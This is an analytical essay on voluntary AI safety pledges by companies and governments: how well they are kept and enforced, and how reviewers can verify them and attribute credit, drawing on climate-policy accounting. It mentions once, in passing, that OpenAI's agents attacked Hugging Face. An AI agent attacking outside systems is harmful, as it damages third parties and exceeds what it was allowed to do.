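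In Paris the developers went back to using the word "commit" but qualified it. In the text on Government.nl, they promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let in an outside evaluator could arguably keep that promise by continuing to refuse. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four documents.

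### Whether companies kept the earlier promises

The best evidence on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025), which scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

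A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of a safeguard. The weights may still have been protected, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But a foreign government relying on the promise would know no more than the researchers did.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a document by a set date. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories, and Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the six signatories without one. xAI published a draft at the deadline, promised a revision within three months and finished it in August.

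*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all of the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and a clear level of capability at which the company would pause. The lack of a clear pause level is more serious for Seoul, because its strongest promise depends on being able to recognise when a model crosses a threshold. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a poor document could still behave well.

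The companies' behaviour has been harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Neither side could prove its case, because the Seoul text requires "public transparency" but sets no deadline. The British government had announced the commitments but had given itself no role in deciding who was right.

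### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government had asked for such a document, and it became an early model for the Seoul frameworks. The company promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

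Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer would let the least careful ones set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company also argued that no developer could achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Its new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and adds a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

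Critics thought the company had given up the one part of the policy that mattered. Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told Time that he welcomed the extra reporting but worried that danger could now grow gradually, with no single moment that would raise the alarm. The company still promises to pause when it has a long lead, and so would lose little by pausing, but it no longer promises to pause when outsiders would most want it to.

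I think Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, which is a problem for any government that had relied on the old policy. If a government had assured others in 2024 that its leading developer would not train a model it could not make safe, that assurance would have been wrong by March 2026. Anthropic could change the policy without the government's consent and without notifying it. Anthropic is not unusual in this, since in April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

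Lawyers could argue about whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitments. The companies committed not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, which looks like a fixed minimum. But they also wrote that their approaches to everything in the text "may evolve in the future" so long as they explained the changes publicly, which Anthropic did. To make a company's promise last, a drafter has to remove that kind of clause or attach a notice period to it.

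Amodei has moved towards supporting regulation. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he wrote in September that the most effective way to slow development would be to regulate every American frontier developer, with transparency rules and outside audits. This follows from the reasons Anthropic gave in February, because a law would also bind its competitors.

### The dispute over the accord

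Martin judges the accord by the standard his old committee had to meet. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can let a risky foreign investment go ahead if the companies sign an agreement that reduces the danger. By law, the agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. For an AI promise, those four words become four practical questions:

- Would the promised step reduce the danger if the company took it?
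- Can an outsider establish whether the company took it?
- Can someone keep checking after the first year?
- Does the company lose anything if it stops?

The accord does best on the first question. Martin thinks it contains promising ideas, and board oversight and outside audits have helped in other industries. It is mixed on verification. Anyone with access to the company's records could confirm that an audit committee exists, but Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance whom Nautilus quotes, notes that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Auditors who report to the company's board would do the monitoring, and the accord does not require them to tell the government anything. The accord fails the last question because it sets no consequences for stopping.

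Martin's committee can block a deal that companies want, and can fine them later if they break the agreement that got it approved. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching an agreement the company had signed to get a merger approved. By contrast, Trump did not threaten to withhold anything from the six AI companies if they refused to sign, or to withdraw anything if they broke their word.

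Martin also argues that slowing down means moving staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer, and that a company will do this only if extra spending on safety is as profitable as extra spending on capability. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 and has tied up large sums in infrastructure, so it cannot easily give up growth. The accord does not change these financial incentives.

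Londono (2026) is more hopeful in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues that public promises could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish laboratories that break them. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explained that American law lets the FTC act against deceptive business practices, and that a company that breaks a public commitment may have deceived its customers.

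The FTC has used this power against technology companies before. In November 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook agreed to settle by accepting an order. In 2019 the FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty after finding that Facebook had violated the order. The penalty took eight years and two rounds of enforcement because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

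The commission would also need a statement clear enough to be proven false. It could not build a case on what the companies "believe" they "should" do. It could have a better chance with "each of our companies are committed to doing this", at least for hiring an external auditor and setting up an independent board committee, because a company either takes those two steps or does not. It would also have to persuade a court that the broken promise mattered to customers.

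Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But the omission seems to have meant little. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation is expected to compel testimony and documents from executives.

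Other critics think self-regulation is the wrong approach. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, Brookings Institution, 2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, although as FTC chair under Biden she might have been expected to trust the agency's powers (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Recent events support these critics. An internal safety team is of limited use if executives can overrule it, and Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

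Martin is right that the accord compels nothing, and Londono is right that a company takes a legal risk if it advertises a safeguard it has not built. But the FTC punishes companies for misleading people, so a company can avoid that risk by openly withdrawing the promise. Anthropic announced its change in February, so nobody could say it had deceived its customers about whether it would pause.

### What a government can add

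A government can start with deception law, which it often already has. European law is unusually well suited to this. Under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct that a trader claims to follow can count as misleading consumers, provided the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm" and can be verified. A drafter can use those conditions to edit a company's promise before it signs. For example, "We will appoint an auditor by 1 July 2027 and publish its name" meets them, while "We believe each company should work with an auditor" does not. The directive protects only consumers, so it is less useful for promises that a developer makes about models it keeps in-house.

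Standards for auditors would do more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Londono also sees a problem with laboratories choosing their own auditors. Financial auditing had a similar weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to their audit clients and created a board to inspect audit firms, though companies still choose and pay their auditors. A government could regulate AI evaluators in a similar way, by licensing them and requiring them to send it a copy of each report.

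Auditors see only what a company shows them, so employees need a way to report what it leaves out. The Paris governments committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks. This is one of the few promises in the declaration that governments can carry out on their own, and it would make the companies' promises easier to check.

Governments may also have to protect companies that cooperate, because competitors who meet to agree on how fast to develop their products risk breaking competition law. Martin finds it unclear whether Trump's signature means federal authorities would tolerate such agreements. Ferguson has warned companies against using safety to win rules that shut out rivals. A written exemption limited to safety standards, with meeting minutes open to regulators, would resolve this better than a signature on a one-page accord.

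The most valuable addition is a law that replaces the companies' promises if they fail to keep them. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average by 2008. The Commission warned that it would consider legislation if they missed the target. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU passed a law that set a limit of 130 grams and charged manufacturers for each gram above it, and the average fell below 130 in 2013, two years before the limit applied in full. High fuel prices and national car taxes helped, and emissions on the road fell less than in the official tests. Even so, the industry cut emissions faster under the law than under its own promise.

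The EU already combines a law with signatures by letting AI developers sign a code of practice to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. According to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act binds both anyway. A signatory that withdraws keeps all its legal duties and loses only an easy way to show that it meets them. California comes close to this combination by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though they may rewrite a framework if they publish their reasons within 30 days.

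American governments have twice relied on promises first and left legislation for later. On the day he announced the 2023 commitments, Biden said that managing the risks would need new laws and oversight, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ben Buchanan, who helped to write those commitments, told Sanger that the administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not specify under what conditions.

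A better text would name the trigger, such as one signatory missing a deadline or withdrawing. The law should then apply to every frontier developer, including those that never signed. Otherwise a company would do best to stay out while its rivals risked regulation. Just Security made a related point about Trump's June order, that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

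### Citing company promises in a state pledge

A government that lists its developers' promises beside its own should make clear whose promises they are. The wording below does that and commits the government only to its own response. The dates are illustrative, and paragraph 4 assumes that the legislature has agreed to pass the standby law in advance.

> (1) The developers named in Annex C have each promised to appoint a licensed outside auditor by 1 July 2027 and to keep one until at least 2032. We do not count these promises as our own results. (2) By 1 January 2027 we will publish the conditions for an auditor's licence. An auditor may not sell other services to a developer it audits, and must send our national AI office a copy of every report. (3) We will list in Annex C only companies that agree to give us 180 days' notice before they withdraw or weaken a promise. We will pass that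 notice to your government within seven days. Each March we will publish which companies have kept their promises, and refer any that misled the public to our consumer protection authority. (4) By 1 January 2028 we will enact a standby law that requires an outside audit of every developer training models with more than 10^26 operations in our country. We will bring it into force within 90 days if any company in Annex C breaks its promise or gives notice of withdrawal.

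## Judging whether a pledge was kept and what the state contributed

The standby law in that clause takes effect only if a company breaks or withdraws its promise, so someone has to determine whether that has happened. A reviewer, perhaps a panel of experts or a sceptical foreign ministry, also has to judge whether the state kept its own pledge and whether the state caused the result.

Whether a state kept its pledge does not show how much it contributed to the outcome. Suppose a country has ten frontier developers and its government pledges that all ten will test their models before release. After four years nine do, so the government has broken its pledge. But if only three would have tested without its new law, the law led six more developers to test. A neighbouring government that pledges that seven of its ten developers will test, when seven already do, can keep its pledge without contributing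 anything.

### Did the state keep its pledge?

A reviewer can mostly judge whether a state kept a conduct pledge from its own records, which show when the law took effect, the staff on the payroll, the inspections they carried out and the penalties they imposed. Totals alone can mislead, because an office that has fined nobody may oversee well-behaved companies or may have inspectors who never looked for violations. The quickest way to find out is to pull a few case files at random and read what the inspectors did. Even then, compliance may be hollow, because a well-enforced law may require nothing difficult.

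A result pledge requires evidence about the companies, and they hold much of it themselves.

| Fact | Who holds it | How a reviewer can get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law in force, staff, inspections, penalties | The state | Published records and a sample of case files |
| Which models are on sale | Anyone | By looking |
| What a test found | The company and any outside tester | The test report, or a repeat of the test on the released model |
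| Whether the company sells the version it tested | The company | Inspection of its systems |
| What a model kept in-house can do | The company | Inspection, or an employee who speaks up |
| How much compute a training run used | The company and the data centre's operator | Comparing their two records |
| What the company would have done without the law | The company, if anyone | Documents written before the law, and interviews |

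The last row matters only for judging what the state contributed, and a company's own answer is suspect. A developer that lobbied against the law has a reason to say it would have tested anyway, while one that sells to the ministry has a reason to credit the minister.

### What other states can verify

Other governments may not trust the state's records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how rival governments could check each other's claims about AI. They found that most of the possible methods needed years of research, but they were still hopeful because access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector who is allowed into a data centre can count its chips today.

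Scher and Thiergart's first test case was locating AI chips. A state would declare its data centres and register the chips in them. Inspectors would then count a random sample and install cameras to check that none were removed. Nuclear weapons treaties offer a precedent for this kind of monitoring. The method works only for declared sites. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. They also doubted that anyone could reliably find a secret data centre, except perhaps one with more than 50,000 chips. They expected chips that can securely prove their own location to take at least two more years, and Ansari's 2026 review describes that method as close to ready.

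It is harder to show that nobody used the declared chips for a forbidden training run. The data centre could log every job, and inspectors could re-run some of them to see whether the results match. But the re-runs would need a computing site that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which would be hard to build. A cheat could also spread one run across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart see promise in the cruder measure of restricting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, perhaps 128 each. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not work efficiently with the others on training.

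An outsider checking a safety test has to know that the tested model is the one the company uses. Some Nvidia chips have a secure mode that could run only code both sides have approved, which could help confirm this. But the secure mode may not withstand attack by a determined state, and a test of the right model can still miss a danger. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and cover the widest range of claims.

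Scher and Thiergart had in mind governments that would spend billions of dollars to cheat. A company hiding something from its own government is a weaker opponent, so some of these methods should work better for company-controlled outcomes if the government wants to find out. If the government is shielding the company, foreign inspectors again face the harder problem of a state working against them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, adds that researchers have said little about how to combine the methods so that each makes up for another's weaknesses.

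A pledge about a state's own conduct is easier to judge. If a state promised to hire inspectors, for example, a foreign reviewer can meet them and ask to accompany a few on their rounds.

### Three ways of counting credit

The second question, whether the state caused the result, is familiar from climate policy. The *Policy and Action Standard* is a manual from GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and other groups that writes rules for counting emissions. It warns that a country's emissions may rise or fall because of the economy, energy prices or the weather, so a change over time does not show what a policy did. Analysts have to compare emissions under the policy with an estimate of emissions without it. GHG Protocol (2022) lists five steps: define the policy, identify its effects, estimate emissions without it, estimate emissions with it, and subtract. The Öko-Institut,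 a German research institute, used the method on a law from 2000 that gives renewable power priority on the grid, and estimated that the law would probably avoid 100 million tonnes of emissions.

In AI, the no-policy case is an estimate of what companies would have done had the state not acted. The state's contribution is the difference between what happened and this estimate.

In the earlier example of a country with ten developers, six test their models before release when parliament passes a testing law, and four years later nine do. Without the law, one of the six would have stopped testing and two others would have started, so seven would be testing.

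| Developers | Before the law | Four years later, without the law | Four years later, with the law | State contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D and E | Test | Test | Test | 0 |
| F | Tests | Has stopped | Tests | 1 |
| G and H | Do not test | Have started | Test | 0 |
| I | Does not test | Does not test | Tests | 1 |
| J | Does not test | Does not test | Does not test | 0 |
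| Number testing | 6 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The government can truthfully report that nine developers test, that three more test than before, or that two test because of its law. The nine include seven that would test even without the law. The increase of three includes G and H, which would have started anyway, and omits F, which would have stopped without the law.

F tested both before and after the law, so a government that counts only the change since the law was passed will miss the law's effect on it. Without the law, F's managers would have dropped the tests to release a model sooner, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when rivals might not. Keeping F testing protects the public as much as making I start. The number of developers that test can even fall when the law is helping. Suppose competition becomes so fierce that in the fourth year five developers test with the law, but only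 two would without it. The number has fallen from six to five, so opponents will call the law a failure, but the state's contribution is three developers.

### Companies that act before the law does

A contribution of two is too low if G or H started testing because it expected the law. They might have read the bill and hired testers early, or hoped to persuade parliament not to regulate them by testing voluntarily. If both acted for these reasons, only five developers would have tested without the state's intervention, and the state's contribution is four. If only one did, it is three.

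The no-policy case should therefore start when the government first made a law likely, for example by publishing a bill. A reviewer can compare that date with when each company began hiring testers, and can also check whether similar companies that the law would not cover began hiring them at the same time.

Companies may also be preparing for another government's law. If G and H began testing because they sell in Europe and expected the EU to enforce its AI Act, the EU deserves the credit. But suppose either the AI Act or the pledging state's own law would have been enough. Each government would then find that the companies would have changed even without its own law, and conclude that it had contributed nothing. Since the two laws together did change both companies, the governments would have to estimate their contribution jointly.

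Climate researchers often set this problem aside. When Data-Driven EnviroLab, a research group, estimated what city and company pledges could achieve, it assumed that these efforts would not change how fast governments or other companies acted. *Global climate action from cities, regions and businesses* (Kuramochi, Smit and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that casts doubt on this assumption. Policy in the EU and Britain aimed for electric cars to make up 35% of new car sales by 2030, and carmakers' own promises would have raised this to 48%. The companies may not deserve all the credit for the extra 13 percentage points. Kuramochi and colleagues describe a loop in which governments set targets and carmakers respond to them and to each other, and several countries were already considering bans on new petrol cars.

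### Double counting in climate pledges

When a government, a city and a company all promise to cut emissions from the same power station, adding up their promises counts the same tonnes three times. *Bridging the emissions gap* (Hsu, Widerberg and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of pledges by about 5,900 cities, 76 regions and 2,200 companies. If everyone kept them, global emissions in 2030 would be 1.5 to 2.2 billion tonnes lower than under existing government policies. But if governments also met their Paris pledges in full, the extra cut from the city, region and company pledges would be only 0.2 to 0.7 billion tonnes. Most of the cuts they had promised were already included in their governments' pledges.

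Researchers commonly separate the two by comparing the rate of reduction each target requires. If a country promises a 40% cut and one of its cities promises 50% over the same period, only the city's last ten percentage points count as additional.

Estimates of the overlap vary widely. *Integrated assessment of international climate mitigation commitments outside the UNFCCC* (2017) found that eleven initiatives could cut 5 billion tonnes a year by 2030, but that up to 80% of this might overlap with national pledges, which at the upper end would leave about 1 billion. Its highest estimate of the overlap for 2020 was 70%. *Climate commitments of subnational actors and business* estimated the overlap for that year at less than 1 billion tonnes out of 2.9 billion, or about a third. The first study measured cuts against a world with no climate policy and the second against existing policies, which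 partly explains the difference.

The overlap also lets governments claim credit they haven't earned. According to *Beyond national climate action*, the EU and Japan could exceed their national pledges if their cities, regions and companies kept their promises, even if the pace of action elsewhere stayed the same.

AI pledges are more prone to double counting than climate pledges. National inventories record most emissions where they occur, and countries that trade emission cuts under the Paris Agreement must adjust their accounts so that only one of them counts each cut. Governments have not agreed which country should count an AI developer's actions. All nine governments that signed the 2026 Paris declaration could report Anthropic's safety tests, and adding up their reports would count one tested developer nine times. A review system could assign each developer to a single state, such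 as the one where it is headquartered. Other governments would then report only the steps they took themselves.

A total can also improve because a country or company is no longer counted. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found in 2026 that the gap between countries' climate pledges and their policies had apparently narrowed. The main reason, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), was that analysts had removed the American pledge from the calculation after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Similarly, if J moved abroad, the government it left could announce that all the country's developers test their models. A reviewer should use the list of companies as it stood on the day of the pledge and account for each one that leaves.

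### Laws that write down what companies already do

Suppose instead that all ten developers already test their models when parliament makes testing compulsory. The state contribution is zero on the day the law takes effect, but it may grow. If, without the law, F would have stopped testing in the third year and G in the fifth, the law keeps one developer testing from the third year and two from the fifth. A reviewer in the second year would find that the law had changed nothing. The law would also bind an eleventh developer that opened later and had no habit of testing.

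Writing existing practice into law can also do harm. If developers each run twenty tests and the law requires five, some may cut back to five and say that they comply with the statute. They would all still count as testing, so the reviewer has to check what the tests consist of. A government reporting such a law honestly would say that its developers already tested their models and that the law now prevents them from stopping.

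### Warning signs

Before any results come in, reviewers can often spot a pledge designed to claim credit. One sign is that it doesn't say how the state will bring about the outcome. Under GHG Protocol's manual, analysts must similarly identify the individual policies behind a broad plan, such as a goal to raise energy efficiency by 20%, before they can assess it, because different policies could have different effects. If a government pledges "responsible AI development", the reviewer should ask which law, contract or licence will bring it about and which office will use it.

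A target the country has already nearly met is also suspicious. According to NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025), nine of 25 large emitters, including India, Russia, Türkiye and Australia, were clearly on course to meet their 2030 pledges without new policies. UNEP also cautioned in 2025 that some new pledges were no more ambitious than existing policies, Mail & Guardian reported. The state may still have contributed, because its own policies may have made the target easy, and governments still have to carry those policies out. The reviewer should ask for the figure on the day of the pledge, the trend in the years before, and the reasons for that trend.

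Some governments list company announcements as their own achievements, as they have done with investment figures in trade deals. An announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, even of what the companies will do. Kuramochi and colleagues calculated that climate initiatives would cut emissions by 16 billion tonnes a year by 2030 if they met their aspirational goals, but the targets that individual cities, regions and companies had set for themselves added up to only 2 to 2.5 billion.

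The last sign is that nobody has a duty to report. Without one, companies and ministries will publish what makes them look good and omit the rest. Of the 220 international climate initiatives that Hsu and colleagues examined, fewer than a quarter had regular monitoring or reporting. A government with no AI law may have an innocent reason for one of these signs, such as a bill still in parliament. If a pledge shows all four, reviewers will have almost nothing to check.

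### When a range or a plain list serves better

Every no-policy case is a guess, since nobody can observe the country without its law. This problem is worse in AI than in climate policy. Emissions come from millions of sources, so errors about a few of them hardly matter. The example has only ten developers, so a wrong guess about one company changes the estimated state contribution by half.

The people making the guess may also have an interest in the answer. A government can make its contribution look larger by assuming that companies would have behaved terribly without it. Climate pledges already have a similar problem. Türkiye, for example, has pledged to keep its 2030 emissions 41% below its own government's forecast, which still lets emissions rise.

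An outside body can reduce this temptation by asking each developer about its plans before the government publishes a bill. If the body publishes its own forecast at the same stage, nobody can adjust it later to suit the result. Afterwards, reviewers can compare the developers with similar ones that the law does not cover. The GHG Protocol's manual allows such comparisons for policies already in operation, but they may be useless for AI because the leading developers sell in many of the same markets and respond to the same laws.

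Reviewers can also change the doubtful assumptions and see how far the answer moves. In the example, the doubts concern F, G and H. If F would have carried on testing, and G and H would have started anyway, eight developers would test without the law and the state contribution is one. If F would have stopped, and G and H moved only because of the bill, five would test and the contribution is four. The government should then report the range, in words such as these:

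> Nine of our ten developers test their models before release, up from six when parliament passed the law. We estimate that five to eight would do so if we had not acted, so we claim credit for one to four. Annex E lists the companies we are unsure about, the evidence on each, and the forecast that an outside body published before we introduced the bill.

A range is useful when the reviewer can name the companies in doubt. If the range would run from zero to nine, the government should instead list the law it passed, the inspectors it hired, the models it refused and the fines it collected. A list is also better in the first year or two, when companies have had little time to respond, and when several governments have passed similar laws at about the same time. A list always suits a conduct pledge, because the state promised only to take those steps.

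The list does not show whether the law made any difference. A government thinking of copying the law needs at least a rough estimate of its effect, and should get it from someone other than the government that passed the law.
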